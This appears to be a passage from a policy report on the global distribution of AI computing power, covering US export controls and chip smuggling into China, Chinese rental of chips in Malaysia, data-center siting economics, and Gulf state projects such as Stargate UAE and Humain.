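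Under the conditions, published in the Federal Register, a seller can ship at most half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to users in the United States. If American customers bought 800,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers could buy 400,000, which would equal all the Nvidia compute they had bought legally by the end of 2025. Buyers must also screen their own remote users. The policy doesn't help Chinese-owned companies in other countries, because BIS still presumes it will refuse their applications. In April, Epoch AI was uncertain how the policy would affect legal sales.

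### Chips made in China

Domestic production can't currently replace Nvidia's chips. If world sales grow by 25% a quarter, as assumed earlier, and Nvidia keeps 60% of them, Nvidia will sell about 17 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei will make fewer than 700,000 if its output stays below 4% of Nvidia's, as Epoch AI expects. That would be less than 2.5% of the compute added worldwide. If China relied on Huawei alone, its share of the world's AI compute would therefore fall quickly from about 10% today.

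The difference is even larger between individual sites. Colossus 2, in the United States, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, one of the largest data centers in China, while the United States as a whole has only about seven times as much compute on its territory as China. Chinese companies disclose so little that a larger Chinese site could exist. But if Horinger is typical of the largest ones, a Chinese developer has fewer places for a very large training run than the national totals suggest.

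### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI estimates a 90% probability that the true smuggling figure falls within the range in the table. Smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the compute in China at the median estimate, about a fifth at the low end, and more than half at the high end.

Epoch AI makes two estimates of the quantity of chips smuggled into China, one from chips leaving legitimate supply chains abroad and the other from chips reaching buyers in China. It runs simulations that draw thousands of values for every uncertain number, then combines the results.

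The estimate of chips leaving the supply chain starts from indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of the compute:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company that sent them on to China. The case involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents.
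- Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Leaving aside the details of the simulation, the calculation is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × accuracy of the allegations ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's central values, 80% for accuracy and 25% for detection, would give about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Its median for this side of the estimate is 530,000 because it also discounts the individual cases. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro chips, since the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, and it allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went there.

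The estimate depends most on the detection rate. The same formula gives 2.3 million at a rate of 10% and 282,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI relies on studies of other crimes, in which authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion cases and 33% of corporate fraud cases. It prefers these to drug smuggling because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can trace earlier deals through company records. The comparison is reasonable, but the resulting rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

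The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Selling these chips isn't illegal within China, so many sellers advertise openly. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found almost 100 shops. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. It allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, for which the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in smuggled sales. It then adds about a fifth for chips obtained in other ways. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

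The two medians are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because some of the same chips appear in both kinds of evidence. Both ranges are also so wide that they would overlap even if one median were twice the other. Although Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower median, the blended figure of 660,000 is nearer the higher one because averaging random draws from two distributions with long upper tails raises the median.

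Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, used that figure to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's total includes about 23% more chips than ChinaTalk's but 47% more compute, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips are from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market also follows CNAS's, so the three estimates aren't independent.

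In trade records, China reported $3.2 billion of server imports from Malaysia that Malaysia didn't report as exports. If those servers contained the same mix of chips as those in the Supermicro case, they held about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some may have contained no AI chips. The 180,000 can't simply be added to that median, because Megaspeed's missing chips had also been in Malaysia and may be among the servers that China recorded.

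### Renting from a foreign owner

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US license to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for a data center in Malaysia. Some exporters doubted that this still applied after the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Until November 2026, however, renting the same chips needed no license. Chinese companies that wanted to use Nvidia's best chips abroad therefore had a strong reason to rent them instead of owning them, which probably helps explain why ownership data show so few Chinese-owned chips outside China.

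The largest well-described arrangement involves ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. ByteDance planned to use them for AI research outside China and to serve customers worldwide. Aolani would own and operate the cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, and Nvidia considered the arrangement legal. ByteDance couldn't have bought the chips for use in China because the January relaxation excluded them, as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* points out.

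At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster would match 90,000 H100s, about a fifth of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. Tom's Hardware also reports that ByteDance was considering using more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, which would add the equivalent of about 17,500 H100s.

Aolani may have limited control over the chips it owns. It had about $100 million of hardware, while the new cluster would cost around $2.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware finds it unclear who would pay. If ByteDance provided the money through long-term commitments, Aolani would still legally own the chips but would have little freedom to give them to anyone else. ByteDance could then count as the owner under Epoch AI's test, which is based on who controls the compute.

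Megaspeed appears to have been involved in rental as well as possible smuggling. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The building belonged to YTL, a Malaysian company. The parties in the two cases were:

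| | ByteDance cluster (planned) | Alibaba chips in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Owner of the chips | Aolani Cloud | presumably Megaspeed, Singapore |
| Operator | Aolani Cloud | Speedmatrix, Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed |
| User | ByteDance, China | Alibaba, China |

A count by ultimate parent assigns the chips in Johor to Malaysia, Singapore, Singapore and China in turn.

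No one has published a total for Chinese rental abroad, but these cases suggest its scale. If the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites were as fast on average as the missing ones, they were equivalent to about 190,000 H100s. ByteDance's planned cluster would bring the total to 280,000, equal to about a sixth of the compute inside China. Counting all of it as used by China would raise the country's share of the world's 2025 stock from about 8% by owner, including smuggled chips, to about 10% by user. The share by user would be lower if Megaspeed also had non-Chinese customers, but including Chinese rental from other companies would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

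### Malaysia as a host

Malaysia had 55 data centers in operation in November 2026 and had approved 117 projects in total, according to the Singapore newspaper *Business Times*. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Most of these buildings may not contain AI chips. Those with AI chips raise Malaysia's site share, but they don't raise its user share when the tenants are Chinese or American.

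That position makes Malaysia dependent on two foreign governments and their companies. When the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List in November 2026, the Malaysian investment authority prepared a notice advising all data center operators not to house the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The trade ministry said that Malaysia would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Malaysia thus helped the American government cut off companies that had no American parent. Analysts cited by CNA warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth.

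### What American law allows at the end of 2026

The remote access rule of November 2026 closed much of the gap between owning and renting. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, is to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, connects its timing with the Megaspeed affair, which had contributed to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a week earlier. The present position is roughly this:

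| Transaction | American license |
|---|---|
| Selling B200s to a buyer in China | Required, and outside the January relaxation |
| Selling H200s to a buyer in China | Required, with case-by-case review and a volume cap |
| Selling either chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Required, with refusal presumed |
| Selling either chip to a Malaysian-owned cloud company | Required since 19 November 2026 |
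| Using a data center's chips to provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100-equivalents | Required, but existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
| Providing Chinese companies with less than that | Not required for the rental itself |

ByteDance's planned cluster would be almost 120 times the rental threshold. Aolani would also need a license to receive any chips that had not yet arrived in Malaysia. Buying servers built outside the United States wouldn't avoid the rule, which has no minimum for American content and covers chips inside foreign-made equipment, as Morrison Foerster explains.

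The exemption for recommendation systems could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on one to choose videos for each viewer. The same chips can also train a language model, so an operator would have to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running. The *Wall Street Journal*'s description of ByteDance's plans, as relayed by Reuters, suggests that much of the work in Malaysia would fall outside the exemption.

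Small rentals also remain possible. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as narrowing, but not completely overturning, the older policy on remote computing. The rule counts data centers together only if they are linked, so a Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100-equivalents from each of 100 unconnected operators, for a total of 70,000. These would be useful for inference but a poor substitute for a single cluster in training.

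### The projected gap in use

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, published in December 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares how much computing power each country uses. It projects that the five largest American developers will have about 10 times as much as the five largest Chinese developers, and that the United States as a whole will use about 8 times as much as China.

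If both ratios refer to the same date, they also show how concentrated the compute is in each country. The five American developers would account for a share of American use 1.25 times as large as the Chinese five's share of Chinese use:

10 ÷ 8 = 1.25

If the Chinese five used 40% of their country's compute, for example, the American five would use 50% of theirs.

The national ratio is close to the others that the evidence supports. The United States leads by about 7 to 1 by location. By owner, it leads by about 10 to 1 if smuggled chips count as Chinese, and by about 15 to 1 if only recorded ownership counts. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, puts the US lead at 9 to 1. Several of these figures depend on the same chip data, so their agreement only modestly supports any one of them. Recorded ownership is clearly the worst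 guide to what Chinese developers can use. Any projection of use depends on whether the new controls work. The gap would widen if Chinese companies lost most of their rented chips and could not replace them.

### Chinese models on American chips

Many Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run them. American-owned data centers rent chips to companies that sell access to these models (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bresnick argues that the spread of American infrastructure therefore helps Chinese developers win users they couldn't serve with China's own chips, which brings the developers revenue and China influence. The new rule largely doesn't affect this business, because it concerns who receives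 the computing power, not which model runs on it.

Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to use a DeepSeek model. It could do so in several ways, and the user share would differ even if the model and the chips were identical:

| Who runs the model for the bank | User share |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on chips it owns or rents | China |
| Amazon, which charges the bank for each answer | United States |
| The bank itself, on chips it rents | Brazil |

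All of this use belongs to the company that runs the chips for its own purposes. When Amazon or the bank runs the model, DeepSeek can't direct the chips to other work or switch them off, and it doesn't normally see the bank's data. The bank could also replace the model with an American one the next day and keep the same computing capacity. There is a case for counting the use as Chinese, since each answer comes from a Chinese product and may strengthen its developer's position, but the popularity of Chinese models needs a separate measure.

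The distinction could matter more under the new rule. If a Chinese developer lost access to the chips it rents in Malaysia, it could release its model's weights and let foreign companies serve the same customers. The chips might then do the same work as before, but that work would count toward another country's user share.

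## Why data centers are built in some countries and not others

Malaysia hosts AI chips for both American and Chinese customers, although it isn't an especially cheap place to run them. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), calculates the cost of providing AI compute in 85 countries, and Malaysia ranks in the middle. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centers. These costs explain little about where companies build, mainly because chips account for most of the expense and their price is about the same everywhere.

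### The cost of an AI data center

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of building an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Servers and other computing hardware, of which AI chips are the most expensive part, account for $30 billion. Buildings, land, cooling and electrical equipment account for the other $14 billion.

To compare these one-time costs with running costs, Epoch AI multiplies them by a factor that covers both wear and the cost of capital. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model, the servers run at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overhead add 14%:

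1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.6 billion a year

One gigawatt of servers then has roughly these costs:

| | One-time cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other computing hardware | $30 billion | $7.2 billion | 75% |
| Buildings, land and other equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 19% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 6% |

Epoch AI's own yearly total is lower, at $8.5 billion, presumably because it uses different equipment prices. By either total, free electricity would reduce the yearly cost by only 6 or 7%. Free land would save even less, since land makes up around 1% of the cost of construction and equipment.

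Chip prices vary between companies, but each company pays the same price wherever it builds. Electricity costs may matter more to companies that design their own chips than these figures indicate. By the conversion rates given earlier, a megawatt of H100s costs about $36 million and a megawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 chips about $8 million, so electricity is a larger share of the cost of running Amazon's chips.

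### The Carnegie model

In a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate what a 100-megawatt data center would be worth to its owner in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. The value is the sum of future income minus costs, with later amounts counting for less. The estimate includes revenue, the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes, and the time until the chips start running.

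The owner in the model is a hyperscaler that fills the building with Nvidia's GB200 chips and pays from its own cash, at a cost of capital of about 6% a year. It earns the same revenue in every country. The model averages the case where the owner waits for a grid connection and the case where it runs on-site gas turbines or engines until the connection is ready.

The American version of this data center is worth about $10 billion. Several changes would reduce that value:

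| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot instead of cool climate | $60 million |

The loss from a delay may look small, since the site would earn almost $200 million a month. But the owner doesn't lose a year's revenue. It receives that revenue, and all later revenue, a year later. At 6%, the cost of waiting is roughly:

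$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

This is close to the model's result, which therefore depends heavily on the cost of capital. For an owner whose capital cost 16%, the same calculation gives a loss of about 14% of the project's value instead of 5 or 6%. The model may also understate what an AI developer loses by waiting, since the developer could fall behind faster competitors.

The time from project approval to the first running chips is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking by value largely follows these times. The Emirates comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany last. Because the gaps are small, a change in speed can move a country several places:

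| Change | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| United States nine months faster | 2 | 1 |
| United States one year slower | 2 | 5 |
| India one year faster | 5 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates 18 months slower | 1 | 4 |

The order of the countries is less certain than the finding that speed matters. The American times are based on 20 projects, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because queues are getting longer. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company, Colt. The baseline also leaves out war risk in the Gulf and India's announced tax holiday, which could be worth more than $500 million to a site of this size.

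The assumption of equal revenue matters even more. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5%, more than a one-year delay lowers it. Cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips were within 10% of each other in most of the ten countries in January 2026, but 23% higher in South Korea. If that premium applied to a new site, it would raise the site's value by almost 40% and probably put South Korea first. The assumption is more likely to hold for data centers that serve customers worldwide.

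*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, compares the costs of a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and the United States. It finds similar totals, with cheaper energy in the United States. This supports the idea that the Emirati lead comes from speed, though the comparison does not model the time needed to connect large sites to the grid.

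### Getting a grid connection

Phillips-Robins and colleagues blame most delays on the electricity grid. They collected reported waiting times for new data centers, mainly from the International Energy Agency:

| Place | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Tokyo region | more than 5 years |
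| Malaysia | under 3 years |
| United States as a whole | 1–3 years |

A new site may need a longer power line or a larger transformer, and large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America. In the Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. American developers often avoid the wait by generating their own power. The Abilene data center in Texas got its permit for gas turbines 11 days after applying, and its first phase was running within about a year and a half of starting construction.

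Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American projects that wait for the grid take 30 months, a year less than the German average. On-site power therefore seems to make less difference than they suggest when they write that, without it, American timelines would look more like Germany's.

### The World Bank model

Lokshin's paper, from July 2026, addresses a different problem: why countries with cheap electricity sell so little compute to customers abroad. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of an hour of GPU time in this model, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Buyers then compare the delivered price from each country, which in simplified form is:

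delivered price = production cost × delay factor × (1 + trust premium)

The delay factor raises the price of inference according to how long data take to travel between the two countries. It doesn't apply to training, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. The trust premium is the extra cost of relying on a country whose government or laws worry the buyer. It depends on both countries, so the same data center can have different premiums for buyers in different countries.

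Suppose GPU time costs $2.00 an hour in the buyer's own country and $1.70 in a country with cheap power. With a trust premium of 15% and a delay factor of 1.05, the foreign prices are:

training: $1.70 × 1.15 = $1.96

inference: $1.70 × 1.05 × 1.15 = $2.05

The buyer would train models abroad but run them at home. A trust premium above 18% would make training cheaper at home too. In Lokshin's results, distrust between developing countries and buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all of the developing countries' potential exports.

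A higher cost of capital also puts local operators at a disadvantage. If their rate is ten percentage points above a hyperscaler's, each GPU-hour costs them $0.29 more, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest countries.

Siberia may be an example of how trust in a location depends on the buyer. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*, Chinese companies are using data centers there, while Western technology companies have largely left Russia.

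Trust is harder to measure than electricity prices, and some of the model's other inputs also involve judgment. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, which contains the input data, describes a grid reliability index based partly on scores that Lokshin assigned. The finding that production costs differ little between countries is therefore more certain than the exact effect of distrust.

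### Where the two models agree and differ

Both models lead to the conclusion that cheap power is a weak advantage because hardware costs dominate. They aren't fully independent, since both take construction costs from the same index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. Their other assumptions differ considerably:

| | Carnegie | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 10, mostly rich | 85 |
| Cost of capital | the same low rate everywhere | can be much higher for local operators |
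| Customers | the same revenue everywhere | depend on network delay and trust |
| Construction time | the main difference between countries | not among the listed input data |

The Carnegie model fits an American hyperscaler choosing where to put its next data center, while the World Bank model better fits a local company trying to sell compute abroad. A hyperscaler that builds in Malaysia can bring cheap financing and existing customers, so it avoids some of the obstacles a Malaysian company would face. This may help explain why American companies own so much of the compute outside the United States and China.

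*The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), another World Bank paper, also concludes that institutions, policy and risk affect which countries specialize in cloud services.

### Customers, network delay and data rules

Developers can train a model far from its users, but data centers for inference need to be closer to them, according to GZERO Media (2026). Distance makes little difference for a chatbot, though, because it may take several seconds to write an answer and sending the data across an ocean adds only a fraction of a second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think delay is unimportant for most current uses but expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation.

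Limits on sending personal data abroad can attract inference to a country regardless of speed, because users' questions often contain personal information. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tested this by comparing data center openings in 158 countries before and after each change in these limits. By the end of 2024, 71 of those countries had adopted limits at least as strict as those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

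Most countries showed no clear response to the laws. But in countries whose industries mainly sell to consumers, about a third more data centers opened after the laws changed. Without the laws, those countries would have had roughly 22% fewer sites. Openings of cryptocurrency mines, which handle no personal data, did not rise, so a general policy of attracting data centers is a less likely explanation for the increase.

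The study counts buildings rather than AI chips, so it can't show how much these laws change a country's share of AI computing power by location. The laws could reduce the world's total demand for computing while increasing the number of data centers in the countries that adopt them.

### Comparison with what companies have built

Neither model explains national shares on its own. The Emirates ranks above the United States in the Carnegie model, yet the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute. The model estimates the value of adding one data center, but not how many a country has room for. The United States generates about five times as much electricity as all the Gulf states together, and the largest buyers of chips are American. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but hosts only about 10% of the world's AI compute, because export licenses and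 low domestic production limit its supply of chips.

Foreign investment is a better test because it leaves out companies building at home. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly $800 billion in announced foreign investment in data centers of all kinds between 2016 and September 2025. Adding up its figures by destination gives Western Europe 42%, East Asia and the Pacific 31%, and the Middle East less than 4%.

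Western Europe's large share of announced projects fits the World Bank model, since the region has many customers and laws that foreign buyers trust. The share is hard to explain by cheap power or fast grid connections. Customers probably attract the plans, but slow grid connections can delay openings for years and limit how many of the planned chips end up running.

Kyrgyzstan is weaker evidence for the importance of trust than it first appears, because cheap electricity is of little use to a data center if the grid can't supply enough of it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes strained electricity systems and limited network connections in Central Asia. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan together had only about 4,700 server racks in 2025.

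### Electricity and local opposition from now on

Electricity could soon have more influence on where data centers are built, mainly through its availability rather than its price. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that power, capital and data are replacing chip supply as the main limits on the growth of frontier computing. If so, countries with spare electricity would gain a larger share of new chips. Electricity prices could also matter more if competition cut data centers' profits.

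*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the strain on each region's power system in 2030 by dividing data centers' electricity demand by generation capacity. Ireland's ratio approaches 0.5 and Oregon's exceeds 0.25, while Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.10. The strain could be greater, because the forecast puts six large companies' use at only 239–295 terawatt-hours in 2030. Epoch AI expects AI data centers worldwide to need more than 100 gigawatts by then, or about 600 terawatt-hours a year at 70% load.

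On-site generation may help American developers less in the future, because GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. But the shortage of grid connections is smaller than official queues suggest. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of their requests when they have to pay for a place in the queue. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could connect another 110 gigawatts of data centers if the new centers reduced their use of the grid 1% of the time.

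Local opposition is harder to overcome with engineering. American developers have often avoided it by moving to friendlier states, but legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest bans are unlikely to pass.

Even without a ban, a slowdown could change national shares quickly because the world's stock is growing so fast. Suppose opposition and power shortages reduced the American share of new chips from 78% to 50%, while the world's stock still grew 2.5-fold in a year. The American site share would then fall from 72% to about 59%:

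(72 + 50 × 1.5) ÷ 2.5 = 58.8

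## The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced about 11 gigawatts of AI data centers in their two largest projects alone, but very little of it was running in late November 2026. American companies will operate or use much of what opens first, so the two countries' shares of world compute depend heavily on how compute is counted.

### Running, under construction and announced

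The largest project under construction is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, projects about 253,000 H100-equivalents from the first 200 megawatts and 2.02 million from the full gigawatt. That is 1,265 per megawatt for the first phase and 2,210 for the remaining 800 megawatts, presumably because later buildings will get faster chips. The table applies the higher rate to other capacity due in 2027 or later, so its estimates for that capacity are rough.

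| Project | Status in late November 2026 | Megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Running | – | about 7,000 in late 2025, with licenses for 19,000 more |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Under construction, due December 2026 | 200 | 253,000 |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | Planned | 800 | 1.8 million |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Planned | 4,000 | 8.8 million |
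| Humain's AMD cluster, Saudi Arabia | Running | – | – |
| Humain's Nvidia B300 chips | Due from late 2026 | 14 | 15,000 |
| Humain's Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | Due in 2027, subject to final agreements | 70 | 155,000 |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia, first phase | Under construction | 100 | 220,000 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | Out to tender | 100 | 220,000 |
| Humain and xAI | Announced | 500 | 1.1 million |
| Humain's largest campus | Early planning | 6,000 | 13 million |

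Adding the Saudi rows together could count the same chips twice, because some rows list chips and others list buildings that may hold them. The Microsoft figures come from its November 2025 statement that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the Emirates and licenses for another 60,400.

A 2025 ranking put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with 188,000 AI chips and 6,400 megawatts of power capacity, according to The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025). Most of that capacity was probably only planned.

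### Who is behind Stargate UAE

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the five-gigawatt campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as leader of the consortium. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. Microsoft has a minority stake and a board seat, which it got by investing $1.5 billion in 2024.

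*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study of four Gulf deals, reports that the Emirates provides the land, while G42 pays for the project and owns the facilities. G42's subsidiary Khazna constructs the buildings. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips too. OpenAI and Oracle are the operators, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae.

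Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. If the agencies used OpenAI's services, that computing would still count as American under the definition of user share.

No part of the campus appears to be live. Epoch AI's figure of zero may be out of date, because its newest satellite image is from November 2025. That image shows two partly built halls of 100 megawatts each. But more recent reports also say the campus has yet to open. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), from 17 November, describes the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". An earlier target was the third quarter of 2026, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*.

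Epoch AI still considers December feasible, although a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman is more than a year late. Epoch's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which assumes that eight more halls are built about as fast as the first two. In Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*, G42's spokesperson gave no confirmed date for the rest of the cluster or the wider campus.

### Humain and its customers

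Humain is the Saudi state's AI company. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is its chairman. Aramco, the national oil company, owns 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain has said it wants to handle 7% of the world's AI work by 2030, with 6.6 gigawatts of capacity.

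So far it runs much less. Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reports that a cluster of AMD's MI355X chips was live by the end of August 2026 and serves customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. The size of this cluster is the main unknown in any estimate of Saudi compute.

Humain's next chips will come from Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes a first phase of about 6,000 B300s, starting in the last quarter of 2026, and a second of about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 of the 84 megawatts. Humain has not said whether the 84 megawatts count toward its earlier targets, which included 500 megawatts over five years.

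In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for chips that would draw roughly 25 megawatts, and the other $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt. At Epoch AI's typical price, 25 megawatts of computing hardware would cost about $750 million, so the $293 million would cover only around 40%. Nexithon Technologies interprets the split as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips.

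Humain is also building at Oxagon, an industrial zone in the Neom development on the Red Sea, with the Saudi company DataVolt. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that work has started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a smaller planned total of 360 megawatts, opening in phases from the end of 2027. The first customer, the Dutch neocloud Nebius, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts. DataVolt wants to sell compute from Neom to other countries, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026).

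Two other projects are at earlier stages. In October Humain invited bids for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, with an option to double it, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). It has also chosen a contractor for the basic infrastructure of its six-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor is joining at the planning stage, so its selection is little evidence of when chips might arrive.

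Humain's projects differ in who operates the chips. Humain will run its own Nvidia data centers, but Amazon will run the cloud in a joint "AI Zone", where the two companies plan to invest more than $5 billion. Amazon is also building an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia, which Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, expects to open in 2026.

### License terms

A preliminary agreement between the American and Emirati governments would reportedly allow up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the Emirates. The Emirati company G42 would get 100,000, and American companies with data centers there would get the other 400,000. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the yearly maximum would be about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, of which 250,000 would be Emirati-owned.

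The American government has announced much smaller approvals. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each allowance was worth an estimated $1 billion, based on figures in Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

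The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a rack of 72 GB300s uses 140 kilowatts, as The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports. The power for 35,000 chips is therefore:

35,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW ≈ 68 megawatts

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need about 100,000 chips, and G42's allowance would cover only a third of that number. The rest would require further approvals for G42 or licenses for an American partner. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 chips a year, which would be just enough.

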